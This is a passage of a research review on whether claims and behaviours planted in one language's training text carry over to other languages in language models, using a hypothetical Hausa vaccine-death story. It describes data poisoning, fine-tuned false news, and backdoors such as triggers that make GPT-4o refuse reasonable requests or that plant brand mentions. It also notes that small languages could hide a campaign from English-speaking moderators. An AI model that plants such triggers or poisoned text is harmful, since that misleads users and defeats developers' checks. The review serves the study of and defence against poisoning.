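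Tokenizers that split words of smaller languages into many fragments could also limit how much a model carries from one language to another. *Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) tested this by training 39 one-billion-parameter models with token lists that gave non-English languages more or less room. More room made the models' internal representations of their two languages more alike, but learning one language helped with the other no more than it did with less room. Whichever token list the model used, adding English text improved text prediction in French, made little difference in German and slightly worsened it in Arabic and Chinese. The study measured text prediction and planted no facts, but its results suggest that giving Hausa a better share of the token list would not by itself carry more Hausa claims into English.

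### When the name is the same in both languages

"Katsina" is spelled the same in Hausa and English, so the name may well have the same tokens in both languages. This gives the Hausa story an advantage that the facts about Cultramive lacked. Gaber and colleagues deliberately excluded this help by writing names in different scripts, and they did not test two languages that share a script.

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025), Blum, Filippova and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained tiny models of about 2 million parameters on invented facts such as "Alice Brown was born in Berlin". They wrote the facts in two artificial languages with different words but the same names, cities and years. All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language in which they appeared. Recall in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%, and it generally rose with the share of facts that the training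 text stated in both languages, which was at most 30%.

Shared names probably explain part of the contrast with the near-zero scores of Gaber and colleagues, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to say how much. The tiny models were trained only on a few kinds of simple statement, many of them in both languages. Blum and colleagues also report plain accuracy, which can be high even when seeing a fact in the other language helps much less than seeing it in the language being tested.

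The researchers attribute the variation to when a model starts to treat its languages separately. If it learns to tell them apart before it learns the facts, it tends to store the facts separately too. This is more likely when the languages are easy to distinguish and when knowing the language helps predict the content, for example if Spanish texts mentioned Madrid much more often than German texts did. Transfer improved when the researchers used new facts, each appearing in only one language, to even out how often each city and year appeared in the two languages.

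Hausa and English share a script, which makes them somewhat harder to tell apart than English and Arabic and so makes the Katsina story more likely to cross from Hausa into English. But Hausa text presumably mentions towns in northern Nigeria far more often than English text does, and by this account that encourages a model to keep what it learns about them in Hausa. The shared name might be enough to overcome this, but no one has planted facts in Hausa to test it.

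### Removing real facts from Persian text

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed real facts from Persian web text instead of adding invented ones. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and computer code and continued its pretraining on 60 billion tokens of the filtered text. If the model could still answer questions about those facts in Persian, it probably drew on what it had learned in English. The set-up is realistic because developers often adapt models to smaller languages by continuing their pretraining.

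Oji and colleagues' test has 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. For each fact, the model must give the true sentence a higher probability than four false ones, so guessing would score 20%. They used two kinds of false sentence. The easy kind uses wrong answers drawn at random from other facts of the same type. The hard kind uses wrong answers that are plausible for the subject, such as other big Iranian cities as the birthplace of an Iranian. With the easy kind, a model can match a Persian-sounding name to the only Iranian city on the list, even if it has learned nothing about the person.

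These are the results with hard wrong answers:

| Persian text in training | Accuracy in Persian, all facts | Facts the model gets right in English | Facts it gets wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| All of it | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| Without sentences that name both the subject and the answer | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
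| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

The transfer score is the model's accuracy in Persian on the facts it gets right in English. It was 39.9% when every sentence that named the subject was removed. Oji and colleagues compare their results with a floor of 26.0%, the score of the English-only model, which can get some Persian questions right without having trained on the language. But that figure covers all 500 facts. The English-only model scores 27.5% on the facts it gets right in English, which is a fairer floor for the 39.9%. The difference of about 12 points seems to be real transfer, since the model that scored 39.9% stayed at the floor on the facts it got wrong in English.

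Oji and colleagues describe this as very limited transfer, but that depends on the comparison. With the full Persian text, the model scored 59.7%, or 32 points above the floor, and what it had learned in English was enough for nearly two-fifths of that gain. This fraction is approximate because each model gets a slightly different set of facts right in English. Transfer would have looked stronger with the easy wrong answers, where the score was 49.9%.

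The experiment is also relevant to cleaning training data. Removing only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer lowered Persian accuracy by 6.6 points, while removing every sentence that named the subject lowered it by 14.2. Oji and colleagues suspect that models piece facts together from neighbouring sentences. If so, a model may still learn the story from the rest of the Katsina article after a filter deletes the sentence "the vaccine killed eleven children".

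Of the 500 facts, 114 concern subjects from the Persian-speaking world. These subjects have a median of 284 mentions in the English training text, compared with 196,000 for the other subjects. The transfer score for the Persian-related facts was 25.0%, close to chance and no better than the English-only model's 29.2%. But the model got only about 24 of these facts right in English, so the score represents roughly six correct answers, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 45%. Mention counts across the whole test give firmer evidence. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions transferred at about the floor, while facts about subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million mentions reached 46% to 51%.

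### How often a claim would have to appear

A transfer score of 39.9% is compatible with equivalence scores close to zero, because famous facts can appear often enough to cross between languages even though each foreign exposure has almost no effect. On the curve-based estimate from Gaber and colleagues, a foreign exposure is worth 0.09% of a native one. The 196,000 English mentions of a typical well-known subject would then be worth about 176 native exposures, enough for a model to learn a good deal. The 284 mentions of a typical Persian-related subject would be worth a quarter of one. This comparison is loose, because the estimate is shaky and comes from other models and another language pair, and because most sentences that mention Einstein don't say where he died.

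Planted text is rarely repeated that often. A story on one Hausa website, or on fifty that copy it, would fall far short of 1,000 mentions, let alone 100,000. A network as large as Pravda could repeat its main themes often enough, but it already publishes many of them in the languages it wants to reach, so it has less need for transfer. These results suggest that pretraining is unlikely to carry a one-off invention into other languages, and more likely to carry a falsehood that is already common in the source language.

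The models in both experiments are much smaller than those behind commercial assistants, and no one has repeated the experiments at that scale. Finished commercial models carry more facts across languages than these scores suggest, and in one experiment, false claims added to an already trained model spread widely. The planted facts are also simpler than most disinformation. "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks" links a name to a single property, whereas the Katsina story links a town, a vaccine, eleven deaths and a cover-up. A model might carry over a vague association between the town and vaccine deaths without the details, and multiple-choice questions about single properties would probably miss that.

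Oji and colleagues tested transfer only from English into Persian, so their results apply more to falsehoods popular in English that might surface in Persian answers than to Hausa falsehoods that might surface in English ones. The evidence on transfer into English is mixed. With word-by-word translation, Gaber and colleagues found that facts moved more easily from Arabic into English (17.9%) than from English into Arabic (7.3%). In the models that von Rad and colleagues trained, however, adding any of the four other languages made English text prediction slightly worse. All of these models were also trained on plenty of text in the non-English language. Half of the bilingual models' training tokens were in Arabic, Russian or another widely published language, and the Persian corpus contained 60 billion tokens, about 40 times as many as the largest Hausa collection mentioned earlier.

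## False claims and behaviours added to an already trained model

The Katsina story could also enter when a developer further trains a finished model that already works in both Hausa and English. False claims added at this stage have crossed between languages far more often than facts that researchers planted during pretraining, but results range from almost complete transfer to none.

### False news in one language, questions in nine

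Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, ran the first direct test. They took 100 real news stories and added a false detail to each. The false version of a story about an AI art exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, for example, mentioned a leaked report that some of the works contained hidden messages meant to manipulate visitors. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote 100 articles from each true story and 20 from each false one. The 10,000 true articles stayed in English. A translation program translated the 2,000 false ones into four high-resource languages (German, French, Chinese and Russian) and four low-resource languages (Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian).

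Lu and Koehn trained nine copies of Llama 3 8B, a Meta model that had already finished pretraining. They gave each copy all the true articles plus the false ones in a single language. One copy got the false articles in English, and each of the others got them in translation. This imitates a developer whose filters catch falsehoods in English but miss them in other languages. They then used 1,000 English examples about the true stories to teach each copy to answer questions. A tenth copy received no false articles.

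The researchers asked every copy 100 questions about the false details in all nine languages, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer contained the detail. People who had not seen GPT-4's verdicts checked a sample and reached much the same judgments.

| Language of the false articles | Language of the questions | Answers with the false detail, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | The same | At least 60 |
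| High-resource | Another high-resource language | Often over 40 |
| Any | English | At least 20 |
| Hausa | Hausa | 82 |
| Hausa | Any other | At most 11 |
| No false articles | Any | Almost none |

The model in the last row had never read the false articles and almost never produced their details, so the other models must have learned them from the planted text rather than guessed them.

The figures conflict on the case closest to the Katsina story. By one, Hausa articles affected at most 11 answers in 100 in any other language; by the other, they affected at least 20 in English. Perhaps the 11 leaves out English, or the 20 leaves out Hausa. Lu and Koehn also found that articles in languages less similar to English affected fewer English answers, so Hausa was probably near the bottom of the range, at around 10 or 20 in 100. Either figure is far below the 82 in Hausa itself.

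The most likely reason is that Llama 3 8B was poor at Hausa. On maths and science questions, a version of the model scored 92% in English, 64% in Urdu and 30% in Hausa. A model can memorise a Hausa article token by token without linking it to much of what it has learned in English. A newer model with better Hausa might repeat more of these stories in English.

GPT-4 checked for the false detail in whatever language the answer used, so some answers counted as spread would also have puzzled the person asking. When the questions were in a high-resource language other than English and the planted articles were in a different one, 30% of the answers included text in the language of the planted articles. This often happened with questions in low-resource languages too. A user who asks in Urdu and gets a reply partly in Russian may not be able to read the false claim.

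### Why the stories spread so far

Gaber and colleagues, whose models learned invented facts during pretraining, got equivalence scores close to zero. Several differences could explain why Lu and Koehn saw so much more transfer between languages.

Gaber's models were still learning both languages when they were trained on the facts, while Llama 3 could already translate between French and English. A new claim in French could therefore reach English through existing connections between the languages. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with the results of Blum and colleagues, whose tiny models tended to store facts separately for each language once they could tell their languages apart, as Llama 3 can. Perhaps the tiny models had too little else to connect their languages, because they knew only a few kinds of simple statement.

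The exposure was also much more concentrated. Each false story took up one in 600 articles (20 of 12,000), while a fact with 1,000 exposures in one language took up one token in 360,000 in Gaber's smaller models. Very little training came afterwards to weaken the stories, and the models seem to have learned some of them nearly by heart. A model's perplexity is roughly the number of next tokens it is choosing between. On the Armenian false articles, perplexity was 3.43 for the original chat version of Llama 3 and 1.09 for the model trained on them, which was almost certain of every token.

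The wording of the questions also helped to draw out the false details. One question asked what controversial discovery had been made about some of the artworks, which presupposes that there was one. The nurse in Leeds gives similar hints when she mentions the vaccine, the deaths and Katsina, but a parent who asks whether the measles vaccine is safe gives none. Lu and Koehn also asked 100 general questions about the same stories, but they scored those answers for accuracy and detail, not for how often a false detail appeared without prompting.

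Every false story in the experiment also had a true English version, whereas the Katsina story has none. A false French article about the exhibition agreed with 100 true English ones on nearly everything except the hidden messages, so the model only had to add one detail to a story it was also learning in English. An experiment that left the stories out of the English articles would better show how an invented event spreads, and the rates might be much lower.

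For these reasons, the rates apply best to a developer who continues pretraining on a small corpus containing a lot of planted text. The largest Hausa collection mentioned earlier, at 1.54 billion tokens, is big by this standard. At about 1,000 tokens per article, someone would have to plant around 2,600 articles telling the Katsina story for it to make up the same one part in 600 of that collection.

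### Replacing what a model already knows

The false details in these stories conflicted with little that the base model had learned, since it had presumably never seen the articles. A claim that measles vaccines are deadly has to override what a model has already learned. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested how much false text this takes. They paired each of 52 simple facts with a plausible wrong answer, such as Marseille for the capital of France or a tiger for the fastest animal. They prepared true and false texts in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. Then they continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, only on these texts.

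When a tenth of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer to 5–9% of questions. This rose to 27–33% when half were false and to over 55% at nine tenths, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. (The abstract reports over 55% when half were false, but the detailed results do not support this.) Wrong answers were still a minority when half the texts were false, presumably because the models had already learned the right answers. The share of unclear answers, which matched neither version, stayed at roughly a quarter to a third throughout, so the extra false text mostly turned right answers into wrong ones.

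Models also tended to keep giving the right answer for a long stretch of training and then switch suddenly. When all the texts were false, the shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. A developer who tested a model just before the switch could easily conclude that the false text had done no harm.

In the earlier measles vaccine example, 95% of the Hausa pages on the subject were false, a share at which Churina's models usually gave the false answer. That result supports the idea that the ratio of false to true text matters for such claims. But those models were trained only on about 52 facts, so the percentages won't apply to a real Hausa corpus.

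Churina and colleagues also asked the questions in Russian, using a native speaker's translations. As training on the English texts continued, the model gave fewer correct answers in both languages. In English, the false answers increasingly replaced them, while in Russian more of the answers became unclear. The researchers interpret this as a weaker form of transfer, in which the English texts make the model less likely to answer correctly in Russian but don't reliably make it give the false answer.

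Another possible explanation is that the models' Russian may have got worse, since the training texts contained no Russian. Answers that matched neither version counted as unclear, and these included garbled text. The training also did some general damage. Scores on a test of common sense fell sharply, much more than when the researchers trained on true texts alone. When the researchers asked the models to justify false answers, the early explanations were fluent but wrong (one said that helium has four protons), and after more training they broke down into repetition and fragments. Asking the same kinds of questions in Russian about facts that the false texts had not contradicted would test this explanation.

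### Changing one fact at a time

Model editing offers a cleaner test because it lets researchers change one fact through one language and then check whether the change appears in another. They find weights that strongly affect the fact and adjust them directly, so that, for example, the model gives a new name when asked who the British prime minister is. People who plant text can't do this to someone else's model.

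In *CLM-Bench* (Hu, Zhou and Xiao, 2026), the researchers wrote 1,010 false facts in Chinese, many of them about Chinese history and literature, and matched them with English versions. They put 1,000 edits at a time into four models, in Chinese, in English or in both. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B with two of the editing methods, MEMIT and PMET:

| Method | Language of the edits | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
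|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Chinese | 63.2% | 19.6% |
| MEMIT | English | 44.4% | 75.5% |
| PMET | Chinese | 41.8% | 19.5% |
| PMET | English | 43.2% | 19.6% |

MEMIT scored 44.4% in Chinese after edits made in English, but probably hardly any edits carried over in either direction. The score gives credit for each token that matches the new answer, so a model that hasn't learned the answer can still get part of it right. PMET's edits appear to have failed altogether, since the English score was about the same whether the edits were in English or Chinese, yet the model still scored about 42% in Chinese and 20% in English. An unedited model would probably score about the same. The cross-language scores also barely changed when the number of edits rose from 10 to 1,000, which is consistent with few edits carrying over.

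Hu and colleagues compared how Chinese and English edits of the same facts changed the model's weights. The cosine similarity between the changes was between 0.03 and 0.04, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they have nothing in common. When the researchers edited in both languages at once, the combined change was almost exactly the sum of the separate ones, so the model was in effect learning two facts, one in each language.

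In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found that edits made in one language have less effect in more distant languages but do not always vanish there. They edited Llama 3.1 8B in English and counted how often the new answer was then more probable than the old one. With the most successful method on one of their two datasets, this was true of 97% of facts in English and 90% in German, but only 54–59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. The test is lenient because, if the model had not learned the old answer in Urdu, for example, the new one may have been more probable by chance even before the edit.

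They also worked out why the edits fall short. An edit makes one layer of the model respond to an input pattern, k₁, by adding a change, r₁, to its output. The same question in Urdu produces another pattern, k₂, and a successful edit in Urdu would add another change, r₂. When the Urdu question reaches the layer, the English edit adds α × r₁, where α measures how strongly k₂ sets off the edit. The missing part is therefore r₂ − αr₁. To see what it consists of, Verma and colleagues split r₂ into a part that points along r₁, which is γr₁, and a part at right angles to it, written r₂⊥. This gives

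‖r₂ − αr₁‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r₂⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

An edit can fail because the question in the other language barely activates it, which makes α too small. With the ROME method, α was 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese and under 0.03 for Hindi and Urdu. Even a large α would not help with r₂⊥, because the English edit has no component in that direction. In all four languages, r₂⊥ was about 0.9 times as long as r₁.

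To test this, the researchers trained the model to produce similar internal patterns for translations of the same fact. This raised α to between 0.52 and 0.86 but left r₂⊥ about as large as before. Success rates rose from 47% to 59% in Urdu and from 34% to 40% in Chinese, hardly changed in Hindi, and fell from 73% to 61% in German. The model also lost 4 to 8 points on a test of language understanding. The geometry is only part of the explanation, since the size of the gap correlated weakly (0.11 to 0.22, depending on the language) with how much worse the English edits did than native ones.

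One method does carry new facts from one language to another. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Edit Once, Update Everywhere*, gave Llama 2 7B new facts in English and asked about them in Chinese. The model scored 94.8 out of 100, compared with 49.9 using ROME. From Chinese to English it scored 93.5, compared with 44.1. After English edits, scores in ten other languages ranged from 86 to 93. The researchers first trained the model to answer in one language from a statement in another. They then stored each new fact as text, rather than writing it into the weights, and included it in the prompt with the question. The model translates what it has just read, much as an assistant does on the retrieval route.

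The failure of the other edits is limited evidence about planted text. Hu and colleagues and Lu and Koehn both used Llama 3 8B, and claims from Chinese articles appeared in English answers while claims edited in Chinese did not. An edit changes a few layers on the basis of one short sentence, whereas training on articles can change weights throughout the model and exposes it to the claim in many wordings. The results are more worrying for corrections, because if a company edits its model in English to remove the Katsina story, people who ask in Hausa may still be told it.

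### Hidden triggers and other behaviours

Training can also add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as the phrase that made the models of Souly and colleagues produce gibberish. In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked whether a backdoor planted in one language also works in others. They added it through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to be an assistant using examples of requests and good answers.

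The main test of GPT-4o used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the model on either French or Chinese examples alone. A fifth of the examples paired a trigger with a refusal to answer a reasonable request. The researchers then translated the trigger and tested it in 12 languages, including the training language. GPT-4o refused 99.5% of the time on average after the French training and 99.7% after the Chinese. The older GPT-3.5 refused 88.7% of the time on average after Chinese training, with a low rate in Thai.

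The results for BLOOM, an open model with 7.1 billion parameters, were much less even. A backdoor in one language almost always worked in that language but often failed in others. When the researchers poisoned data in Portuguese and Vietnamese, one kind of backdoor worked 71% of the time on average across the 12 languages, but more than 98% of the time in several and far less often in others. Across their experiments, transfer was weakest to German, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Thai, none of which was in BLOOM's pretraining data.

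He and colleagues also report an average success rate of 99% across 26 languages, including Yorùbá, where it was 96% after French training and 89% after Chinese. However, the request and trigger stayed in French or Chinese in that test, and only the language of the answer changed. The results show that GPT-4o can refuse in Yorùbá when told to answer in Yorùbá, but the test did not measure whether a Yorùbá trigger would work.

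A partial replication found no transfer between languages. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, trained three models with between 1 and 4 billion parameters on 2,000 examples each in English, Chinese and French. They altered 200 of the answers in either the English or the Chinese set to mention a brand. They tried two ways of writing the altered answers and tested each model in the two languages they had left clean. The brand appeared in 0% of the answers in all 24 combinations of model, altered language, writing method and test language.

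The models barely learned the behaviour in English, so there was little to transfer and the zeros are weak evidence. After English training, one model mentioned the brand in only about 1% of its English answers. The Chinese half of the experiment is more informative, because the models learned the behaviour better there and still didn't show it in English or French.

The two studies also trained different behaviours. GPT-4o could already refuse requests in every language, so the training only had to connect that ability to a trigger. Li's models had to bring up a particular brand, which is harder, and He and colleagues had trouble with the same kind of backdoor in BLOOM until they poisoned two languages. Poisoned examples also made up a fifth of GPT-4o's training examples but only a thirtieth of the small models'. Still, Li and colleagues think the backdoor transferred less well in small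 models mainly because they connect their languages poorly. This fits with the much better transfer in GPT-4o and with the finding that larger versions of BLOOM were more susceptible than smaller ones. If they are right, today's models are more exposed than either of the open models in these tests.

It is tempting to conclude that low-resource languages are the best place to plant a behaviour, because developers check them less. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Reasoning Across Languages*, seem to support this. They trained Llama 3 8B on moral questions with corrupted answers in one of five languages and measured how far its accuracy fell in the others. They report that Vietnamese, which they class as low-resource, did the most harm elsewhere, and that English did very little. But their own results, averaged over the two tests they used, give a different order:

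| Language of the corrupted data | Fall in accuracy in that language | Average fall in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 7.3 points | 7.1 points |
| Indonesian | 17.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Vietnamese | 16.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Chinese | 10.8 points | 4.6 points |
| English | 8.7 points | 4.1 points |

Corrupted Russian data did the most harm to other languages, and Vietnamese data did barely more than Chinese or English data. Corrupted Vietnamese and Indonesian data notably damaged performance in both of those languages. On one test, corrupted Indonesian data lowered Vietnamese accuracy by 22 points but English accuracy by only 1 point. Neither language is as short of text as Hausa, and small differences between languages could come from chance in a single training run. The study therefore gives little reason to think that a planted behaviour spreads further if it starts in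 a smaller language, but it suggests that bad data in such a language hurts its own speakers most.

Training can also produce bad behaviour that nobody specifically planted. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful examples from one narrow field, such as bad medical advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that the effect depends a good deal on the kind of task. A model trained to be a bad tutor behaves worst when tutoring, but it is about equally bad across school subjects.

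If bad behaviour spreads so readily between subjects, it might well spread between languages too, at least in a model as multilingual as GPT-4o, but there seems to be no published test of this. It is also unclear whether text about how AI systems behave, such as many Hausa stories in which assistants lie to their users, would make a model more likely to lie in English.

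## Factual questions put to finished models in several languages

Outsiders can ask finished models such as Gemini or Claude the same question in a dozen languages and compare the answers. These tests cover much larger and newer models than the training experiments do. But outsiders don't know what text the models were trained on, and they can't plant a claim in it to see which languages the claim surfaces in.

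### What counts as consistent

Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages, and researchers measure it in several ways. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the number of facts a model gets right in both of two languages by the number it gets right in at least one. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly in English and 40 in Hausa, with 35 right in both, it gets 65 right in at least one language, so its consistency is 35/65, or 54%. This measure ignores shared mistakes, so if a model repeated the Katsina story in both languages, the matching answers would not count as consistent.

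Other measures count agreement even when the answer is wrong. One of them, RankC, compares a model's highest-ranked answers in two settings and gives the most weight to those at the top. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, used it to check how much a model's most likely next words changed when they translated only the name in an English sentence, for example by putting the Arabic word for Paris into "Paris is the capital of".

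High consistency on any of these measures doesn't prove that a fact crossed from one language to another, because the training data may have contained it in both. In their earlier study of OLMo's pretraining, Liu and colleagues found that consistency with English closely followed accuracy in the other language. They also tried to predict which facts OLMo would recall, using only the number of documents that mentioned each fact. The predictions were correct for 60% to 84% of facts, depending on the language, with Spanish the lowest and Greek the highest. In Arabic, OLMo also recalled 209 facts that seemed too rare for it to have learned. They attributed such cases mainly to transfer, but many concern things like continents and religions, where there are few possible answers and a guess is often right.

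### ECLeKTic

In *ECLEKTIC*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model had probably read in only one language. They took Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages in July 2023: English, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Indonesian, Hebrew, Hindi, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. One was a German article about Tobias Meister, the actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German.

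The researchers sampled 100 such articles per language, each with at least 100 views in 2023, and had Gemini write a question and answer from the opening sentences. Human reviewers then removed questions about general knowledge and added missing context, so that a question about the television series *Survivor* specified the Israeli version. This left 384 questions, from 16 in German to 64 in Hindi. The team translated each question into the other 11 languages and had people check the translations. Models had to answer without searching the web, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged their answers against the Wikipedia text.

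Goldman and colleagues report two scores:

overall success = answers right in both the source and the query language / all questions asked

transfer score = answers right in both the source and the query language / questions right in the source language

Suppose ten questions come from German Wikipedia and a model gets six of them right in German. In Hebrew it gets four right, three of the same six plus one it missed in German. Its overall success from German to Hebrew is 3/10, or 30%, and its transfer score is 3/6, or 50%. The fourth Hebrew answer counts towards neither. A model that answered only one of the ten questions correctly, but did so in both languages, would have an overall success of 10% and a transfer score of 100%.

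The published averages appear to include each question in its original language, where transfer is 100% by definition. Excluding those original-language versions would lower a score of 67% to about 64%.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, transfer scores ranged from 17.2% for Olmo 2 7B to 67.0% for GPT-4o. The newest scores come from *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models. The table gives a selection from both studies. Source-language accuracy is calculated from other figures the studies report.

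| Model | Tested in | Right in the source language | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | 2025 | 9% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2025 | 22% | 40.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025 | 57% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2025 | 64% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 58% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2026 | 5% | 32.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2026 | 28% | 61.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 56% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 53% | 70.0% |
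| Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | 69% | 78.0% |

The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because Bajpai and colleagues asked each question ten times and took a majority vote of three judging models. Models released since mid-2026 may do better.

Even within one study, a higher transfer score doesn't always mean better transfer. Suppose a model is unsure of a fact and gets it right half the time in every language. When it answers correctly in German, it will also be right in Hebrew only half the time, so its transfer score is 50% even though it does equally well in both languages. If a model's chances of answering correctly were spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions, perfect transfer would give it a score of only 67%. GPT-4o scored 67%, but nobody knows how its chances were spread.

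Bajpai and colleagues therefore proposed a score that adjusts for how reliably a model answers in the source language. A score of 85% means that if a model always answers a question correctly in the source language, it answers correctly in other languages about 85% of the time. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, the transfer score rose from 66.0% to 78.0%, but the adjusted score rose only from 81.7% to 84.6%, so most of the apparent improvement came from better knowledge in the source language. The researchers call progress on ECLeKTic "stalled". The median adjusted score was 65% for models with older training data and 75% for models with newer data, but the older group contains only open models and the newer one includes Gemini and Claude, so company and size could explain the difference.

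For planted text, the plain transfer score may still be more useful, since it measures how often a model that gives a claim in one language also gives it in another. The best models in the table do so at least two-thirds of the time.

### Out of a smaller language and into one

Scores differed widely between languages, which the averages don't show. Gemini 2.0 Pro's scores ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts in Japanese to 100% for German facts in Indonesian. Scores also depended on the direction of transfer. Questions in other languages about facts from Hindi Wikipedia had an average score of 78.6%, while questions in Hindi about facts from elsewhere averaged 59.6%.

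Gaber and colleagues also found that invented facts moved more easily from Arabic into English than from English into Arabic. If the same holds for other smaller languages, a claim planted in one of them could reach English speakers more easily than foreign claims reach speakers of that language. This would suit someone trying to hide a campaign from English-speaking moderators, and it goes against the intuition that a falsehood in a small language stays there.

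But the Hindi result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The score counts only facts that Gemini already gave correctly in Hindi, so it leaves out all the Hindi text that Gemini never learned, and a planted claim may well go unlearned too. The English-language press in India also covers many subjects that have no English Wikipedia article, so some of the "Hindi" facts may have reached Gemini in English. Finally, the 64 Hindi questions differ from those written in other languages, and they may be easier to answer outside their original language.

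Hindi also has far more text than Hausa, and ECLeKTic contains no African language. Like India, though, Nigeria has a large English-language press, so a real event in Katsina would probably get some English coverage. A made-up one would get none unless a newspaper reported it.

### Script and names

Scores were highest between languages that share a script. Indonesian is unrelated to German and Italian but shares their script, and facts transferred between it and either language about as well as between German and Italian.

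Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, separated script from other possible causes. They gave ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo, a similar set of questions about local knowledge, to five models that reason in writing before they answer. They adjusted statistically for the strength of each model, the difficulty of the questions from each source language, and how well the model understood text in the query language. After these adjustments, a script shared by the source and query languages raised accuracy by 12 points on ECLeKTic and 13 on MultiLoKo. It made no significant difference whether the two languages belonged to the same family, or whether the question was asked in the source language itself or in another language with the same script.

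Some of this could come from the questions rather than the models. A rare name may have no agreed spelling in another script, so it can be unclear who a translated question is about. Bajpai and colleagues also found that adjusted scores on ECLeKTic were higher for languages with the same script (79%) than for those with different scripts (62%), but scores on mathematics problems and academic questions were almost equal. This suggests that the difficulty lies in connecting the names of particular people and places across scripts.

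Bandarkar and colleagues tested this by starting a model's reasoning with the key name as written in the source language. Across three models, accuracy rose by an average of 2.1 points on questions in a different script and 0.5 points on the rest. This closed about an eighth to two-fifths of the gap between the two kinds of question, depending on the model, so most of the gap must have another cause. They also trained two models to consider which original name a translated question might refer to, but the gains were small. For Qwen3-30B, accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 18.1% to 18.9%.

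To answer a factual question correctly in two languages, a model seems in most cases to need to match the names across them, but matching is not enough. Liu and colleagues measured name matching directly in 12 models and 17 languages. They asked each model to translate the two names in a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", between every pair of languages. When a model could translate neither name in either direction, it gave the right answer in both languages less than 10% of the time. Most of the models designed for many languages could translate at least one name for over 95% of the facts, but the best of them was right in both languages only 64% of the time.

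Adding the English name in brackets after the original raised consistency most in models trained mainly on English. OLMo 2 13B rose from 39% to 55%, while the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rose from 78% to 83%. The larger and more multilingual models probably already had less trouble matching the names.

Familiarity with a name doesn't help if the model learns nothing else about the subject. In one version of their Persian experiment, Oji and colleagues replaced every sentence about a subject with a neutral one that contained the name but no facts. Accuracy in Persian was 28.0%, compared with 32.4% when they deleted the sentences. They suggest that the model formed a shallow Persian version of the name that interfered with what it had learned in English, although the repetitive sentences could also have lowered accuracy.

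A shared script isn't strictly required either. Ai and colleagues compared two similar models and found that the one with a token list more than three times as long, which relied less on fragments shared between languages, was slightly more consistent. Gaber and colleagues had found that spelling Arabic in Latin letters did not improve transfer, while replacing Arabic words with English ones did. A shared alphabet probably matters mainly because it lets languages share whole names.

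The Katsina story already has that advantage, but a story planted in Uyghur or Tibetan would face the script barrier in full.

### Frequency in the training text

How often a fact appears in the training text also limits how well it transfers between languages. For subjects with one to ten million English mentions, the transfer score in the Persian experiment was 51% without any Persian text about them and 82% with it. Even that many English mentions didn't make up for the missing Persian text.

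A campaign that repeats a claim in several languages should therefore do better than one that puts the same effort into a single language and relies on the claim transferring to others. The exception is a claim that would attract attention and corrections in English.

### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't use

A model may have learned a fact and still fail to recall it when asked in another language. Goldman and colleagues tested this by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash more and more help with the ECLeKTic questions:

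| Help given with the question | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| None | 62.3% |
| A general hint to use knowledge from another language | 64.4% |
| The name of the source language | 70.0% |
| The title of the source article | 75.8% |
| The source text itself | 96.0% |

Naming the source language raised the score by almost eight points, even though it gave the model no information about the answer, so the model must have learned some facts that it couldn't recall without a hint. The last row tests reading rather than memory, and it matters most for the retrieval route. Once an assistant has found a page in a foreign language, the language barely hinders it from using the page, at least when no other pages contradict it.

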